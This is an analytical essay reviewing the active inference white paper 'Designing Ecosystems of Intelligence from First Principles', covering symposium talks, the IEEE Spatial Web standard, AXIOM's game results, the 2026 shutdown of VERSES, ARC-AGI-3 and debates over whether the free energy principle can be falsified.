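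Heins was working on a related problem. The programme for the International Workshop on Active Inference (IWAI, 2023), held three weeks later, lists an analytical model of the iterated prisoner's dilemma by Daphne Demekas, Heins and Brennan Klein. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The game resembles the white paper's setting more closely than matching pennies does, because the players' interests only partly conflict. In the same session, Albarracin, Friston, Ramstead and others had a paper on AI systems that explain their decisions through introspection, which addresses the white paper's claim that explicit models are easier to audit. Neither paper shows what was said at the symposium.

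### Software and the actor model

Keith Duggar, a co-host of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, was not on the Institute's advance speaker lists but had a slot on the programme. He compared active inference with the actor model, a way of organising computation that Carl Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 1973. An actor is a small program with a private memory. When it receives a message, it can send messages to other actors whose addresses it has, create new actors, and change how it handles the next message. It can't read another actor's memory, and no central controller sets the order of events.

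Duggar presented the two as deeply connected, and as a joint departure from centralised, step-by-step thinking about computers and minds. An actor's private memory corresponds to the factors that an agent in the white paper's network does not share, and both designs depend on addressed messages. But the actor model specifies only how messages travel and leaves their content to the programmer, so an actor can send a likelihood, a posterior or a photograph. The model would not prevent a network of actors from counting a shared prior six times, as in the dark room.

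Messages between actors can arrive in any order, so the receiver's conclusion should not depend on the order. Likelihoods from independent observations meet this requirement because they multiply to the same product whichever report comes first. Updated beliefs don't, because what an agent broadcasts depends on whose messages it has already absorbed. If the white paper's network is built out of actors, this is a second reason to send likelihoods, besides avoiding double counting. Duggar's abstract doesn't discuss this. It describes a comparison of the two frameworks and mentions no program or proof that joins them.

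Aswin Paul led a hands-on session on using the Python package pymdp to simulate sophisticated inference, the kind of planning that defines the white paper's stage S2. Sophisticated inference doesn't require a second agent. Its recursion runs over the agent's own future beliefs, whereas Boiten's runs over other people's. Paul's examples came from a 2021 paper by Friston and others, or resembled its experiments. So this part of the programme already existed as code that viewers could run, at least for small problems.

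Bert de Vries, Dmitry Bagaev and Bart van Erp were also due to speak, but what they presented is not known. De Vries's group at Eindhoven University of Technology develops software that passes messages on factor graphs, the architecture that the white paper recommends. He spoke at the September workshop about how "mere mortals" might design active inference agents. Sanjeev Namjoshi described a textbook, code notebooks and other teaching tools that were still in progress. He called active inference "relatively nascent" and hoped these tools would help it grow as deep learning had from the early 2010s. "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" was forecasting large-scale use of active inference while the field's basic teaching materials were still being written.

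### Looser uses of the term

Other speakers used the symposium's vocabulary for quite different projects. Inês Hipólito applied the free-energy principle to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable, and hoped to learn how to improve ecological conditions. In a literal ecosystem like hers, a forest and the atmosphere constantly affect each other, but they don't have to hold copies of the same factor or send each other probabilities, so the white paper's account of communication explains little about them.

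Shanna Dobson stretched the meaning of "shared intelligence" the furthest. Her title calls it an "Infinity-Curiosity Type", and her abstract combines a theory of sleep and "dark consciousness" with an AI that thinks in infinity categories, structures from a very abstract branch of mathematics. The mathematical objects she names are real, but she doesn't say which agents would share intelligence or what they could send each other.

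## The streams on the Spatial Web and language models, and the paper's forecasts

Two months before the symposium, the Institute hosted a talk on the network standard, the most practical part of the white paper. Denise Holt gave the talk, *Active Inference AI & the Spatial Web* (Holt, 2023), as the founder of Spatial Web AI. She also took part in the IEEE working group behind the standard, according to *Who is Denise Holt?*, a biography published by AIX Global Innovations, the company she now runs.

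Holt's profile on Qwoted, a site that connects journalists with experts, makes a commercial case for the Spatial Web. It says that people, places and things, physical or digital, will all need to be searchable, that anyone left out will be "invisible in Web 3.0", and that making sense of so much data will take large-scale AI. Here the network needs agents so that people can find things in it, which reverses the white paper's reasoning that agents need addresses so that they can send one another beliefs. Both could be true, but a searchable index of the world would be useful even if no agent on it performed active inference.

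The biography also describes Holt as the first to formally introduce the combination of active inference and the Spatial Web, and the archived talk as the first academic record of it. The white paper had recommended the same combination six months earlier. At the 2024 symposium, Holt extended the subject to renormalising generative models, in which each level summarises the one below over larger stretches of space and time.

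### What became of the standard

Friston and colleagues called a shared modelling language and transaction protocol the first and key step towards their network. That step has largely been taken. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* reported an early vote in which the working group accepted both the Hyperspace Modeling Language and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol. On 28 May 2025, the IEEE Standards Association's standards board approved the full document as IEEE 2874-2025 (IEEE SA, 2025).

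The approval is less independent of the white paper than it may look, because VERSES, whose researchers recommended the standard, also helped to create it. According to *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved*, the Spatial Web Foundation wrote the base specification. Holt's profile names Dan Mapes, a co-founder of VERSES, as the foundation's director, and VERSES claims to have been "instrumental" in defining the standard and getting it approved. The IEEE's reviewers accepted the specification, but this doesn't show that other engineers had felt the need for one.

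IEEE (2025) describes the standard's purpose as connecting hardware, such as drones and sensors, with software, including AI systems. Among other things, the standard defines a way to request data about whatever lies within a given distance. In the dark room, this would help a searcher find the others and ask what they had touched, but it wouldn't show whether their answers already included a prior that everyone shared. Companies can also ignore an approved standard, and no large network of belief-sharing agents appears to run on this one yet.

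### Language models as a rival and as a relative

The white paper contrasts active inference with mainstream AI, which by 2023 increasingly meant large language models. In his stream that March, Wanja Wiese asked whether such models could be conscious. He gave a fuller argument in *Artificial consciousness*, published in Philosophical Studies in 2024. From the perspective of the free energy principle, he argues, conventional computers lack at least one property of living systems, a certain kind of causal flow, which could distinguish a conscious machine from one that only simulates consciousness. Because the argument concerns hardware, it would apply equally to a language model and an active inference program running on the same computer. It does not settle how capable either could become.

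Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, argued with Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that language models are atypical active inference agents. A language model predicts its input, as an active inference agent does, and its output affects the world, but in 2023 it lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the consequences. They expected developers to close that loop soon. Kulveit also discussed the comparison outside the Institute, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

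If Kulveit is right, the two camps in the white paper are closer than it suggests. A present-day coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, which is the kind of loop the 2023 models lacked. Such an agent still has no explicit distribution over hidden states that an auditor could inspect, and its parameters usually stay fixed while it works. But these are differences of degree and design, which makes it harder to treat progress in language models as progress by a completely different kind of system.

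Builders of active inference software also had doubts about the approach. In March 2025 the company Lazy Dynamics used ModelStream 017.1 to discuss what is wrong with active inference. Two months later, VERSES researchers Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele, Alec Tschantz and colleagues acknowledged in *AXIOM* (2025) that people usually build active inference models by hand for a single task, and that most applications have stayed small.

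### AXIOM and the stages due by 2026

AXIOM is their attempt to fix this, and the best evidence of what VERSES achieved. The program learns to play simple video games from pixels, without a neural network. It first groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape, and sorts the objects into types. It then builds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that can apply to any object. Another model uses the player's action and the nearest other object to predict the next motion and whether the player will gain or lose points. When nothing in the library fits a new event well, AXIOM adds a component. Every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job, so that after several separate penalties it can learn the general rule that the player loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen.

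To choose an action, AXIOM simulates many sequences of moves and scores each by expected free energy, which here combines expected reward with expected information gain. The researchers designed ten games to compare it with BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. Each agent got 10,000 steps per game. The scores below are total rewards, averaged over ten runs. The second column shows AXIOM without the information gain term, so that it plans for reward alone.

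| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

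AXIOM came first in six games, by very large margins in Gold and Hunt, and tied for first in two. It had at most 1.6 million parameters, against 420 million for DreamerV3, and needed about a twelfth of the time to update its model after each step. It came last in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it matched or beat both rivals in every game. These losses are unlikely to be due to chance, since AXIOM trailed BBF by about five standard errors in Drive and DreamerV3 by about three and a half in Cross.

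The second column is awkward for the theory. Without information gain, AXIOM scored higher on average in eight of the ten games than with it, and it beat both rivals in nine. Several of the differences could be due to chance, but those in Cross and Drive are too large for that. The researchers say this is because curiosity draws the agent towards informative situations that lose it points. They had also designed the games so that success wouldn't depend on difficult exploration, which gave curiosity little opportunity to raise the score within 10,000 steps. That is a reasonable defence, but it still means that AXIOM's success came more from its built-in assumptions about objects than from the feature that distinguishes active inference from ordinary reward-seeking. Heins and colleagues say that they engineered those assumptions, and they leave discovering them automatically to future work.

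VERSES (2025) announced in its press release that AXIOM had beaten "Google's top AI". The comparison was with DreamerV3, a specialised game-playing and control agent from early 2023, so it provides no evidence about Google's large general models.

The white paper's revised timetable put stage S1 in July 2024, S2 in January 2025 and S3 in January 2026. AXIOM, published in May 2025, updates its beliefs and plans for both information and reward, so it meets the description of S1 within a world of coloured shapes. It doesn't clearly reach S2, because it compares fixed sequences of moves, whereas a sophisticated planner would also work out how to change course if it learned something partway through. Friston and colleagues also equated S2 with artificial general intelligence, and VERSES showed nothing close to that. AXIOM has none of the abilities of S3, because it models the other things on the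 screen as objects, not as minds with points of view.

The one good defense of the forecasts is that "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles" defined its stages by what AI can do and didn't promise that VERSES would reach them first. Today's chatbots respond to users' goals and moods, so an evaluator could reasonably credit them with some of S3. But the dates would then hold only because of the kind of system that the paper expected to fall short. The original timetable, with its later dates, has held up better than the 2024 revision, which proved far too optimistic.

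### The end of research at VERSES

VERSES can no longer meet the later dates. Its commercial product, Genius, a platform for business predictions and decisions, went on sale in 2025. Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q1 2026 earnings summary* records a loss of $9.64 million in the second quarter of that year and substantial doubt that the company could continue without new capital. In January, VERSES (2026) announced a restructuring of its workforce. Its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned in February for what VERSES called personal reasons. By April, VERSES was reporting another contract with a financial customer and concentrating on asset managers, a much narrower market than a network of all intelligent agents.

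On 18 June 2026, VERSES announced that it would stop all AI research and operations and had accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer. The board cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of the product and the time it would take to earn revenue. The next day, the exchange Cboe Canada suspended trading in VERSES shares (Stockwatch, *Verses AI suspended by Cboe*, 2026). The company's market value had fallen from about C$146 million to under C$4 million in a year.

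The closure of VERSES is weak evidence against active inference, because a company can fail even when its science is sound, and VERSES was competing for money with far larger laboratories. It is stronger evidence against the timetable, which needed somebody to pay for deployment at scale. The Institute, with its volunteers and small budget, has outlasted its most prominent industrial partner. It devoted its 2025 symposium to industry, and the Active Inference Institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced a sixth symposium, mainly online, for 12 and 13 November.

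### Exploration and scale

Friston and colleagues argued that intelligence would not come from more data and parameters alone, and that an intelligent system also needs curiosity, the drive to resolve uncertainty by acting. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, tests something very similar. It consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the organisers keep some games hidden so that a model can't succeed by memorising them.

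At the launch, people could solve every game, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. Launch-day scores are a poor guide to what the same methods will achieve later, because developers can train new models on similar games. The result therefore supports the white paper less strongly than it first appeared to.

A mainstream model's high score on such a test wouldn't refute the paper's literal claim, because the paper's defenders can point to the word "merely". Developers now train models by reinforcement learning as well as on text, let them reason at length before acting, and surround them with software that manages their memory and tools, so a high score from such a system wouldn't prove that scale alone is enough. The surrounding software can matter a great deal. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* describes a custom setup from Duke University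 that raised a Claude model's score from 0.25% to 97.1% on one game, although ARC Prize denied that the input format was what held models back.

But the claim mattered as a reason to invest in a different kind of AI, and that reason gets weaker if developers can teach language models to explore by adding training and software. Few tests could suit active inference better than ARC-AGI-3, and VERSES was applying AXIOM to it in February, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* (2026). The company doesn't appear to have published a score before it closed. A good score would have answered the doubt that AXIOM's own results raise about information gain, by showing that it helps when a player has to explore to earn any points.

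### English as a common language

The white paper also doubted that natural language could serve as the common language of machines. Developers now build systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task and exchange text and code. These agents don't need to send one another probability distributions in a special format.

The best defense of the paper is that the agents in such a system often run on the same model. Friston and colleagues held that communication requires shared parts of a generative model, and agents built on the same model share nearly all of it, so a word like "enzyme" has the same associations for sender and receiver. Friston and colleagues' doubts about English concerned agents that had each learned separately how to divide up the world, so testing copies of one model can't settle those doubts.

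Agents can also succeed at a task without having combined their evidence correctly. When they communicate in English, they can count a shared bias many times over, just as the searchers in the dark room could when they exchanged posteriors. An agent can explain in English where its opinion came from, but it doesn't have to. This matters less in programming than it might elsewhere, because someone can run the code and see whether it works. The white paper was probably wrong that cooperation would have to wait for a new language. Its case for exchanging evidence in a more exact form is stronger, particularly when nobody can check the answer afterwards.

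### Whether the theory could fail

Critics have long objected that the free energy principle fits any outcome. In the earlier example, the theory predicts that the person indoors will open the curtain, because looking outside gives about 0.25 nats of information and looking at the wall gives none. If they stare at the wall instead, the modeller can decide afterwards that they like the wall, and give it a probability under C, the distribution of preferences, that is 1.3 times that of either view outside. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is about 0.26, which slightly outweighs the information. Staring at the wall then minimises expected free energy, so the theory also fits the opposite of what it predicted.

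Friston accepts part of the objection. In a 2018 interview with Martin Fortier and the Institute's Daniel Friedman, he said that the principle can't be falsified, and compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. Scientists can test whether a particular system conforms to it in a particular way. The philosopher Mel Andrews made a related argument in *The Math is not the Territory* (2021). On this view, the principle is a mathematical structure, and asking whether it is false is a category error. It leads to claims about the world only when researchers use it to build a model and say what each part of the model stands for.

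The distinction is sound, and some work in this field does make predictions that can fail. A researcher can estimate C from one set of choices and test the estimate by predicting another. Isomura's predictions about cultured neurons could have failed, and AXIOM did lose two games. But the distinction also means that the principle's generality can't support the white paper's forecasts. If the principle is compatible with anything a persisting system might do, it is also compatible with language models reaching every one of the paper's stages first.
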